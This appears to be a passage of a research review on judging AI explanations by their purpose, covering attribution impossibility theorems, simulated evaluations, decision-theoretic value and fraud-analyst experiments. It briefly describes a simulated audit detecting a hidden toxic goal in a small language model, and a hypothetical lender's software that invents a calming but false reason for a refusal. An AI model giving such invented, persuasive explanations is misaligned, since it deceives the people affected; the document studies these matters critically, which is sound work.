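| Income | Steady model | Kinked model |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 3 | 3 |
| £25,000 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| £30,000 | 2 | 2 |
| £35,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| £60,000 | −1 | −1 |

For an applicant on £30,000, the plain gradient of the kinked model is a rise of 0.1 in the score for each extra £1,000. This is exactly right between £25,000 and £35,000, but extending it to £60,000 gives a predicted score of 5, when the real score is −1. A line that fits the whole range better will be wrong near £30,000.

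The theorem generalises this. Let d be the error that remains when the best simple model is judged at its worst point:

d(f, G) = the smallest value, over all g in G, of the largest error ℓ(f, g) over all inputs

For incomes from £20,000 to £60,000, the straight line that best fits the kinked model has a largest error, d, of about 0.86. Han and colleagues proved that however well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. They assume only that the error measure is zero exactly when the two models agree. To prove it, they take any explanation, find the input where its error is largest, and draw a new neighbourhood along the straight line from x₀ to that input. The largest error there is at least d because every simple model has an error of at least d somewhere.

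The theorem alone does not show that two sensible uses will conflict, because the second neighbourhood can stretch a long way from the applicant, to inputs nobody cares about. The accompanying experiments are more persuasive. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy, and altered the features that each method ranked as least important for 100 predictions. If a method is good, altering those features should barely change the predictions. Two reasonable versions of this test favoured different methods. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients were among the best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients were best when random noise was added.

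The theorem has an exception when the model is itself in the simple class. In that case, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. For example, "The score falls by 0.1 for each extra £1,000" completely describes the steady model, so it is good for any purpose.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) reports a more alarming result about two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The paper treats using an attribution as a test between two hypotheses about the model, for example that a small rise in income would lower the risk score or that it would raise it. The user must decide from the attribution which is true.

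The result covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a comparison group. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough, a condition neural networks easily meet, and that the comparison group includes people who are not close to the applicant. Under these assumptions, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near the applicant.

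The proof works because a model's behaviour close to the applicant can vary independently of its attributions. Suppose the comparison group is two earlier applicants, on £20,000 and £60,000. Both loan models give them scores of 3 and −1, an average of 1, and both give our applicant a score of 2. By completeness, income gets an attribution of +1 in both models. She will probably take this to mean that her income counts against her and that a small raise would help. That's true of the steady model, but in the kinked one a £1,000 raise increases her score to 2.1. If a user who sees +1 answers "a raise would help" with probability p, the answer is right for the steady model with probability p and for the kinked one with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so averaged over the two models the user does no better than by tossing a coin. Linearity helps to extend the argument to models with many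 features.

Bilodeau and colleagues say that understanding a model is "not well defined without a concrete downstream task". Fixing the task does not make the attribution informative, however. Our applicant's task was definite, and the attribution was still +1 for both models. Once the task is fixed, a better method can replace the attribution. In her case, running the model once more, at £31,000, settles the question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a clearly defined task, simply running the model repeatedly can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

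The theorem also concerns the worst case. If a lender had forced the score to fall steadily as income rises, that would rule out the kinked model, and the natural reading of +1 would be safe. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes from learning theory that an explanation of a single decision provides no real information about a complex model unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that the difficulty also affects neural networks on real data, not only contrived models.

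Rankings of features have a similar problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when two features rise and fall together, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning it orders every pair) at once. Which of the two features ranks higher is a matter of chance. Averaging the attributions of many models avoids this, but a user still has to decide which of the three properties matters least.

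Using one standard for every use, such as the smallest overall error, still requires choosing how to weight errors at different incomes. For example, the straight line with the smallest worst-case error for the kinked model slopes gently downwards, which wrongly implies that a small raise would help the applicant. Anyone who prefers this line has decided that errors at £60,000 matter as much as errors at £31,000, and she has no reason to agree. Law or convention could supply the weights, but the intended use seems the natural place to look.

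This reasoning doesn't apply to models simple enough to explain completely. They require no trade-off, which is a good reason to use them where they work.

### Writing the standard down

If the use sets the standard, someone has to specify what each use requires. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make this one of their main demands in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper for a machine-learning conference in July 2026. They consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but rarely enough. A counterfactual explanation can be perfectly faithful but useless if it requires an applicant to become younger. An image highlight can correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found but add nothing relevant to the diagnosis.

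Under this argument, researchers should state which properties an explanation needs for its intended use and test for those. An auditor might need robustness most, while an engineer debugging interactively might need speed. Proponents also want evidence that a property matters for the task, because they suspect that many precise metrics have no practical meaning.

Their surveys suggest that the field is far from this. Of 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. In another survey, of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The second survey is small. In the first, a language model read the papers, though its answers matched those of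 the researchers who ran the survey in 88% of the 25 cases they checked.

The proposal matches uses with properties but gives no quantities, so "robustness for auditing" doesn't specify how robust the explanation has to be. Another difficulty, Parker warns, is that people often state purposes loosely, so working out what would count as success can take a lot of thought before testing begins.

### Doctors and students

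In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, the best-known attempt to match uses with standards, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that a doctor needs faithful explanations while a student needs plausible ones. They rank applications by which quality matters more, from healthcare, finance and law, where it is faithfulness, to storytelling and education, where it is plausibility.

A doctor uses a language model to predict a patient's risk of epilepsy. The model's explanation lists white blood cell count and serotonin levels as the basis for the prediction. This seems medically sensible to her, so she accepts the prediction. A faithful explanation would have warned her that the model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit and the day of the week of the appointment.

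A student asks a language model what 5! is. A faithful explanation would describe how the network arrived at 120, perhaps by recalling a memorised answer, but this would not teach the student how factorials work. The helpful explanation is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

The student needs the second explanation, but this does not show that an unfaithful explanation is good enough for her. The multiplication explains factorials and makes no claim about the network, so it can't misrepresent the network, just as a textbook can't misrepresent its author's brain. It does have to be mathematically correct, because an equally convincing but wrong explanation would leave her worse off. She needs a correct explanation of factorials, and "plausible" is a poor name for that because a wrong explanation can also be plausible.

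The target can also change while the person stays the same. If a school is deciding whether to rely on the tutor for harder problems, it matters whether the model calculates factorials or has memorised the small ones, and a neat line of multiplication could mislead the teacher as badly as the blood count misled the doctor. The doctor does not always need to know about the model. If it points to an abnormality in a brain recording that she can see herself, she can judge the explanation as an argument about the patient. She needs the explanation to be faithful when she infers from it that the model's judgment is sound.

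This makes sense of an exception that Moshkovitz and colleagues mention in a footnote. They suggest that faithfulness may not be necessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. That seems right if she can check the explanation's claims herself, but wrong if she trusts the output because the explanation makes the model look careful.

So "doctor" and "student" are too coarse to set a standard, which depends instead on the inference that the person will draw. Some uses do tolerate unfaithful explanations. The engineer with ten suggestions can accept an explanation that is often wrong. A lender's summary of thousands of decisions can ignore unusual cases if its readers only need the general pattern. In both cases the explanation is still about the model, and the use limits how wrong it may be.

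### Useful and merely persuasive

Judging explanations by their usefulness is open to abuse, because an explanation can be useful to its makers by winning people over. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% of respondents gave enhancing trust as a goal. If that is the purpose, the most persuasive explanation is the best, whether or not the model deserves the trust. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge, as 44.1% of respondents did, does not help much, because an explanation that agrees with experts may be plausible without being faithful to the model.

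Moshkovitz and colleagues respond by calling for tests of whether explanations help people do better at a task, rather than whether people find them plausible or satisfying. This is an improvement, but persuasion can raise performance too. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on her own and the model is right 90% of the time. Any explanation that makes her always agree with the model will raise her accuracy to 90%, even if it is nonsense. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights worked in a similar but more sophisticated way, and uninformative explanations have helped people in real experiments.

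The gain in this example comes entirely from the model's accuracy. If the doctor moves to a hospital where the model is right only 70% of the time, the same explanations will lower her accuracy to 70%. In Parker's terms, the explanations were adequate in the instances at the first hospital, but they are not adequate for the type of use "helping a doctor decide when to follow the model", because nothing in them varies with whether the model is right. A defender of purpose-relative standards should therefore describe the task in terms of the judgment the person has to make, and include cases where the model fails. This makes it possible, at least in principle, to distinguish usefulness from persuasiveness, but a test that covers only cases where the model does well will still confuse them.

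### Explanations that outlive their purpose

People often reuse explanations for purposes they weren't made for. A lender's engineers might produce attributions to find bugs, its compliance staff might use them in letters to rejected applicants, and an auditor might rely on them two years later. The attributions may never have been checked for any use except debugging.

On Parker's view, this is a mistake by the later users, because a model's adequacy for one purpose is no evidence of its adequacy for another. She sees it as an advantage of her view that it discourages people from trusting a model because of unrelated past successes. An explanation's success in one role is likewise no evidence that it suits another. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* leaves open whether explanations of single decisions can be made fit for auditing at all, however familiar they are in other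 roles.

Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate data when some people generate the data and others use it. Explanations of AI models raise much the same problem, because the engineers who produce an explanation can't test it for purposes they don't foresee, and an auditor who uses it may lack the access to the model needed for a new test.

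Joshi and colleagues make a related criticism of researchers who judge work on a model's internals by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for goals they can't measure directly. For example, a probe may read a property accurately but give no reliable way to steer it, so success on one task does not show where else the finding will hold. Joshi and colleagues think that stating the exact causal claim and the evidence for it would make that clear.

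This is a strong practical reason to make an explanation more faithful than its present purpose requires, since it may later be used for something else. How much the extra faithfulness helps depends on the type of explanation. In the table of classification, steering and knowledge editing that Joshi and colleagues proposed, an explanation that meets the most demanding standard also meets the other two, so a more accurate explanation can serve more uses. With attributions, however, the one that best predicts the effect of small changes may be the worst at predicting the effect of large ones, and no amount of extra effort produces one that suits both. The maker of an attribution can only state what it was tested for, and later users have to check that statement against their own purpose.

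### A comforting reason

Some uses seem to call for faithfulness whatever the consequences. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because its model penalises her postcode. The lender's letter-writing software, which has learned which reasons leave people calm, generates a letter that gives a slightly short savings record as the reason, though her savings had no effect on the score. She is relieved that the problem is so ordinary, saves for a year, applies to another bank and gets the loan.

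The explanation helped her, but most people will still feel that the lender wronged her. This is partly because of harms the story leaves out. She lost the chance to challenge the use of her postcode, and her neighbours may go on being refused. But the lender's answer would still seem wrong even if the penalty was legal, the lender was about to scrap the model, and no appeal would have succeeded, because she asked why and got a soothing answer to a different question.

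Parker's account allows for this, because a purpose can include constraints on how someone achieves it. Her example is the goal of predicting an event "for roughly the right reasons". Similarly, the purpose of the letter could be for the applicant to know why the lender refused her. An invented reason cannot achieve that purpose, only a different one, such as keeping her content or reducing complaints.

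This reply works, but it shows that the fit-for-purpose view sets a standard only once the purpose is settled. The view doesn't determine whether the lender's purpose or the applicant's should prevail. Law and ethics have to decide that, as American law does for credit refusals. A critic could also object that the reply is too easy, since a defender can answer any counterexample by making faithfulness part of the purpose. That objection seems correct, and it means the view can't explain why people are owed the truth about decisions that affect them.

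Graff argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that current methods do not give a model's reasons at all, which raises a different problem for accountability. If that is right, even a completely faithful attribution tells a loan applicant only which inputs moved her score. Unlike a loan officer, the model may have no reason to give her, and she may instead be owed the lender's justification for using the model.

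Even a lender who accepts a duty of honesty needs to know what a refusal letter is for. If a missed payment and a postcode are each enough for a refusal, a letter that names only the missed payment contains nothing false. But it misleads an applicant who is deciding what to change, because the postcode alone would still lead to a refusal.

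## Measuring an explanation by the task it serves

Suppose a lender wants its refusal letters to help applicants choose what to change. To find out whether they do, it could follow real applicants for a year, ask volunteers to play applicants for an afternoon, or compute a score without involving anybody. The two quicker tests are useful only if their results predict those of the year-long study.

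### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave these options the names that most later work uses. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. For example, researchers have doctors use an explanation to diagnose patients and check whether they make fewer mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well people do when given an explanation written by another person.

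Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit almost anyone. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what change to the input would produce a different output.

In functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher measures a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses, without running experiments with people. The faithfulness metrics that Shanklin and colleagues rewrote are all of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such measures are most appropriate when experiments with people have already shown that the property matters, when a method is too immature for such experiments, or when the experiments would be unethical.

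They also ask when anyone needs an explanation at all. Software that sorts letters by postcode doesn't need one, because people have tested it thoroughly and its mistakes are minor. But the developers of a loan model can't list every kind of unfairness they want it to avoid, so they can't test for all of them. An explanation gives someone the chance to notice a kind that nobody listed.

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open how to connect the three levels. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and each method's performance on each task in the cells. Statistical methods could then look for hidden factors that make tasks alike and predict which method would suit a new task. They guessed that these factors would include the user's available time and expertise, and whether she wants to understand one decision or a general pattern. On this view, a nurse trying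 to prevent an error at the bedside and a moderator reviewing abusive posts might need similar explanations, because both judge single cases quickly. However, filling each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

### A trained agent in place of a person

Simulated evaluations, or SimEvals, are a cheaper way to fill in part of that table. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed them for choosing which explanations to test in an expensive study with people.

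The researcher first defines the use case by choosing a dataset, a family of models to train on it, and a rule that gives the correct answer to every question a user would face. She then generates many examples, each pairing what a person would see, such as a loan application and its attribution, with the correct answer. For each type of explanation, she trains a separate machine-learning model, called an agent, to predict the answers, much as a participant in an experiment practises on questions with feedback. Finally, she tests each agent on new examples. If the agent trained on LIME explanations is much more accurate than the one trained on SHAP explanations, the LIME explanations contain more usable information for that task.

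Chen and colleagues tried this on three use cases. In forward simulation, the agent had to predict the model's output. In counterfactual reasoning, it had to predict whether the output would rise if a particular feature increased. Each example in this task used a different model so that the agent couldn't memorise how one model behaved. In the data-bug task, the agent had to decide whether a model's training data contained a systematic error. In the faulty datasets, 10% of the people with incomes above 50,000 had their age replaced with the average age, 38.

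Chen and colleagues took the human forward-simulation results from an earlier study. For each of the other tasks, they recruited 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned 20 to each type of explanation. Each worker answered 15 practice questions and then 15 test questions. In the table, Anchors is a method that explains an output with a short rule, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves serve as the explanation. The agent's figures come from the largest setting Chen and colleagues tried.

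| Use case | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
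| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

SHAP helped people find the bug, while LIME was little help. Only LIME helped them with the counterfactual question. This is probably the clearest experimental evidence that the best explanation depends on its purpose.

One would also expect the counterfactual result from the two loan models that have the same SHAP attribution for income. LIME's weights describe the model's behaviour around one input, so they come closer to answering the question.

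Simulations can also help design the study with people. An agent that saw the SHAP explanations of one person's data detected the bug 63.2% of the time. The detection rate rose to 84% with ten people's data and 99.8% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues therefore showed their human participants the explanations of 1,000 cases at once, as scatter plots.

However, the agent's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well people will do. With LIME, the agent answered nearly every counterfactual question correctly, while people got about 69% right, apparently because many learned to use the explanation and others never did. Chen and colleagues warn against reading anything into small differences between agents. The agents also don't account for how people misread explanations or trust them too much.

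A high score does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. In the three use cases above, the correct answer is a fact about the model or its training, so an explanation can't help the agent unless it carries true information about that fact. But that information can take any form the agent can learn to use. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system would get a perfect score if the question were "Is the model right?" The agent would learn that highlighted punctuation means a mistake, even though the highlights don't reflect the model's reasoning. A simulation will not catch this fault, so it is sensible to follow Chen and colleagues' advice and choose candidate explanations that also do well on measures of faithfulness and stability.

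### What a decision-maker stands to gain

A simulation ranks explanations, but it doesn't show how much a good one could improve a decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to work this out. It describes a use case by the possible states of the world, the prior probability of each state, the available actions, and the utility of each action in each state.

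Their main example is a doctor who has to decide whether a patient should have a biopsy. The state is whether the patient has the disease, and the utilities are:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy | ε | ε |

Here ε is a number between 0 and 1. If the doctor thinks the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected utility of p and doing nothing has a utility of ε. She should order the biopsy when p is greater than ε.

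Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal agent who knows exactly how the available information relates to the disease and always takes the best action. Its average utility when it sees information V is

R(V) = average over v of [ the largest expected utility of any action, given v ]

and R(∅) is its utility when it knows only the prior probabilities. They define three values:

theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅)

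human-complementary value = R(X) − R(H)

behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

X is all the information about the case, such as the scan and the patient's records. H is the decision people make without the explanation, so R(H) is the best an ideal agent could do if it knew only that decision. B is the average utility real people achieve.

An invented example shows how the values differ. Suppose that ε is 0.5, that 40% of patients have the disease, and that a scan divides patients into two equal groups with risks of 70% and 10%. Without the scan, the best policy is to biopsy nobody, which gives an average utility of 0.5. With the scan, the best policy is to biopsy only the high-risk group, which raises the average to 0.6. The theoretic value is therefore 0.1.

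Suppose that a doctor reading the scans unaided recognises 80% of the high-risk patients and orders biopsies only for them. Her average utility is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58. An ideal agent who saw only her decisions could do no better than copy them, so the human-complementary value is 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02. If a heatmap on the scan then helps her recognise 90% of the high-risk patients, her utility rises to 0.59 and the behavioural value is 0.01, half of the possible gain. A better heatmap could therefore add at most another 0.01, which the hospital would want to know before paying for one.

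Guo and colleagues ran a version of the biopsy example on real hospital records and chest X-rays, again with ε at 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of what the ideal agent could achieve with no information. The human-complementary value was about as large. Explanations that showed a similar patient's case carried more information by themselves than LIME or SHAP did, but all the explanations carried far less than the records and scans. This was only a demonstration, since the researchers inferred the "disease", heart trouble, from blood tests and produced the "human" decisions by applying a simple rule to radiologists' reports.

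### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

The framework has a surprising consequence. Let Ŷ be the model's prediction and Z an explanation that some fixed procedure computes from the input and the prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation Z can't help an ideal agent who already has the input X and the prediction Ŷ. Because X and Ŷ determine Z, learning Z doesn't change the probability of disease given X and Ŷ, so the best action stays the same. By the same reasoning, the prediction can't help an ideal agent who has the model's full input.

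Real doctors overlook things in scans, run out of time, and don't always act on what they believe. An explanation can help them by pointing to information they already had but weren't using. This works only if people leave useful information unused, so it makes sense to check that first. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring people's unaided decisions before testing any explanation.

The result depends on two assumptions that don't always hold. One is that the ideal agent already knows how the model's predictions relate to the truth. A hospital that has just bought a model may not know this. If an explanation shows that the model relies on the appointment's day of the week, the hospital learns something it could not have learned from any single patient's record.

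The other assumption is that the input and the prediction determine the explanation. That's true when everyone knows which model is in use, but it can fail when the model itself is the unknown. Two models may give the same answer to the same question with very different activations, so someone could tell them apart by reading the activations but not by reading only the answers. The proof therefore applies most naturally to explanations that support decisions about patients, applicants and transactions. It's a weaker argument against explanations of a model's internals for people investigating the model.

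### What heatmaps of random words can do

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to two published experiments and one simulation of their own. In the first experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In the second, they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The table gives the behavioural value of some of the explanations, measured as the change in accuracy.

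| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of important words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| | Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| | Heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Reasons for the model's preferred label | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| | Reasons written by experts | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
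| Sentiment of beer reviews | Reasons for the model's preferred label | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| | Reasons for both labels | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| Simulated audit | Top sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| | Top three features | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| | Top five features | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The framework accounts for much of the difference between the two experiments. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. On sentiment, people's unaided decisions already reflected almost everything in the explanations. Guo and colleagues argue that a small pilot without explanations would have been enough to predict the disappointing result.

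The simulated audit uses a set-up from audits that look for hidden goals in language models. Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. A judge saw an input, the model's output and short descriptions of the most active features, and had to decide whether the model was the toxic one. The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, so the gain of 0.04 shows what one AI system could do with the features, not what human auditors could do. It kept improving up to the fifth feature, although an ideal agent would have gained almost nothing beyond the third, so the judge was probably making poor use of the information it already had.

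The random heatmap highlights words picked at random, so it can show what the model relied on only by luck. It still gave people seven-tenths of the improvement that the real heatmap did. The real heatmap's advantage was 0.03, and the intervals overlap, so the advantage could be mostly chance. Highlighting might make people read more carefully, or it might persuade them to follow a system that judges reviews better than they do. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

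This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that user performance can't measure faithfulness. An improvement also can't show that people benefited from the explanation's content unless the experiment includes a placebo, as this one did. Comparing 0.10 with 0.07 shows the effect of the heatmap's content. A researcher who compared the heatmap only with no heatmap would have attributed the entire gain to its content.

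If random highlights make people more accurate on the hotel-review task, the gain would last only as long as the model remained better than its users, as with the doctor who always agrees with her model. While it lasted, someone who judges explanations by their usefulness could still say that the task doesn't need faithfulness and that a website could use random highlights.

### Two verdicts on the same fraud analysts

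Most of these experiments used volunteers or simulations. Two studies of fraud detection instead tested professional analysts on real transactions, with a model that the company was using, and reached different conclusions.

The earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), gave analysts information in three stages. The analysts first saw only the details of each transaction, then also the model's estimate of the risk of fraud, and finally an explanation of the estimate as well. The study tested LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method, which works on models made of decision trees. The analysts were slowest and most accurate when they saw only the transaction. The model's score made them faster but much less accurate, and the explanations restored some of the lost accuracy. Someone guided by this result would probably add explanations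 to any system that already showed a score.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same company and the same three analysts, under conditions closer to their normal work. The share of fraudulent transactions was lowered from half to 15%, the actual rate among transactions that reach the analysts. The analysts could also pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do in practice. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300. There were two placebos, one highlighting random features of the transaction and the other highlighting irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in its timestamp.

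Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. Under their assumptions, approving a legitimate $100 purchase is worth $400 to the merchant, because the customer will probably come back. Blocking that purchase costs only $80 on average, because half of such customers complete it another way and 90% return later. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, because the merchant loses the goods and the money and may attract more fraud.

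| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Transaction and model's score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

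The explanations didn't significantly reduce regret or raise accuracy compared with the score alone, and none did better than the placebos. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per decision, which matters when speed is part of the job. This time the score itself raised accuracy, the reverse of the earlier result. But it barely changed regret, because it mainly stopped the analysts from blocking legitimate purchases, and approving fraudulent ones is the expensive mistake.

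The analysts thought the explanations were helping. They said they were sure of their decision more than 10 percentage points more often with a real explanation than with only the score, and they gave the information they had higher ratings. A company that asked its staff whether they liked the explanations would have wrongly concluded that the explanations improved their work.

The later study is the better guide to what would happen at this company, but it has limitations. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the fraud rate, the options, the measure and the sample size at once, so nobody can tell which change reversed the conclusion. Because they had only three analysts, they had to vary the conditions by transaction, and every analyst saw SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last. By the time they reached the placebos, the analysts may have learned to ignore whatever the screen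 highlighted.

The result also doesn't rule out a benefit. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used the same data, reports 90% intervals for regret of 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP and 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone. With intervals that wide, a modest improvement could go undetected.

Martin and colleagues tested whether a simulation would have given the same result as their experiment with analysts. They trained agents on 1,000 transactions to detect fraud from the information that the analysts saw, and tested them on 500 others. The agents' regret was between 7.1% and 10.3% with explanations, depending on the method, and 9.7% without, and the intervals overlapped. As in the experiment, no explanation clearly helped, so running the simulation first might have saved the cost of testing those three methods on people.

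This is a fairly weak test of simulations, though, since two noisy experiments will often both produce no significant results. On individual transactions, the agents predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's own score did. Martin and colleagues also point out that an agent can examine every piece of information, while an analyst may not have time. Leaving out that time limit is a serious omission here, because the clearest effect of the explanations was to slow people down.

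### How typical are these results?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues call these effects 370 studies, but a single experiment often contributes several effects. By their account, roughly half of the experiments provided an explanation, and the explanations didn't significantly improve the quality of decisions.

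An average like this can hide conditions in which explanations do help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed 74 studies from this literature and examined whether participants were told if their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with better results when people got this feedback, with people and AI together outperforming whichever was better alone, and with worse results when they didn't. A plausible reason is that people need feedback to learn when an explanation signals that the model is reliable.

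The studies in that comparison also differed in other ways, and the reanalysis recommends experiments that vary the feedback directly. Still, the comparison fits the fraud study well. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they normally learn from continual feedback on their decisions, and that the experiment gave them none. Explanations might have helped them after a few months of use, and a short experiment can't rule that out.

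### Which qualities people ask for

Researchers who can't run an experiment for every use can at least ask people what they would need from an explanation. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with some experience of investing. Participants imagined using explanations for particular purposes and rated the importance of 12 qualities from 1 to 5. Each expert considered one of five applications, including loans, hiring and medical diagnosis. The experts' ratings differed significantly by purpose but not by application.

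The table shows the average ratings across both groups for three of the qualities. Completeness means the explanation covers everything the model uses or helps the user understand many of the model's outputs.

| Purpose | Faithfulness | Completeness | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging what the system can do | 4.10 | 3.45 | 4.24 |
| Making a decision with its help | 4.22 | 3.34 | 4.07 |
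| Adjusting how it behaves | 4.31 | 3.76 | 3.72 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.04 | 4.19 |
| Auditing the model | 4.66 | 4.28 | 3.60 |

Faithfulness had the highest average overall. It mattered most for auditing, and the experts rated it almost as highly, at 4.61, for improving a model. People seemed most willing to accept less of it when they were getting a first impression of a system. One expert explained that omitting details might help newcomers. But even there the average was above 4, which suggests that users still care whether explanations are true.

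In the survey, completeness varied across uses much more than faithfulness did. Someone making one decision seems to want an explanation that is accurate about that decision, even if it leaves out the rest of the model. An auditor can't accept such omissions. The survey therefore better supports the idea that uses differ in how much of the model an explanation must cover than the idea that some uses can do without accuracy.

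For every purpose, participants also gave high ratings to explanations that include their own limitations and the model's level of confidence. Liao and colleagues observe that few existing methods provide either.

These ratings are opinions about imagined situations from a small sample, and the example of the fraud analysts shows how much opinions about explanations can differ from their effects. Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights, so that a developer could score a method on all 12 qualities and calculate how well it suits each purpose. That would give a false impression of precision. In a weighted sum, a high score for being easy to understand can also offset a low score for faithfulness, even though explanations that are easy to understand but unfaithful are the ones that mislead people.

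### Faithfulness as one criterion among several

The studies so far mostly concern explanations for people who use a model's outputs. Researchers who study the internals of large models have started to ask similar questions about their own work. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that the field lacks good criteria for success more than it lacks methods. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions with some goal other than interpretability itself. They grade such work by how concretely it specifies the action and how well the researchers have tested that the action works.

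Their criteria depend on what kind of action the work is supposed to support:

| Kind of action | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Changing the model's output | Advantage over standard methods, mechanistic faithfulness, generalisation, specificity |
| Deciding when and how to use the model | Better performance on the user's task, ease of understanding, reliability |
| Shaping policy and governance | Making measures such as safety audits feasible and affordable |

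Of the criteria, advantage over standard methods would most change how researchers assess their work. Interpretability researchers often compare a new method only with other interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues would compare a technique for steering a model against a better prompt or a little extra training. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often worked better than methods based on the model's internals.

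An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it correctly identifies the components that cause a particular computation. Researchers can test this by intervening on those components and checking whether the predicted change occurs while unrelated behaviour stays the same. For example, a researcher who claims to have found the part of a language model that compares items when it sorts a list should be able to make the model swap two chosen items. Specificity also requires that the components explain the behaviour better than others would, and generalisation requires that the finding hold for other inputs, training runs and models.

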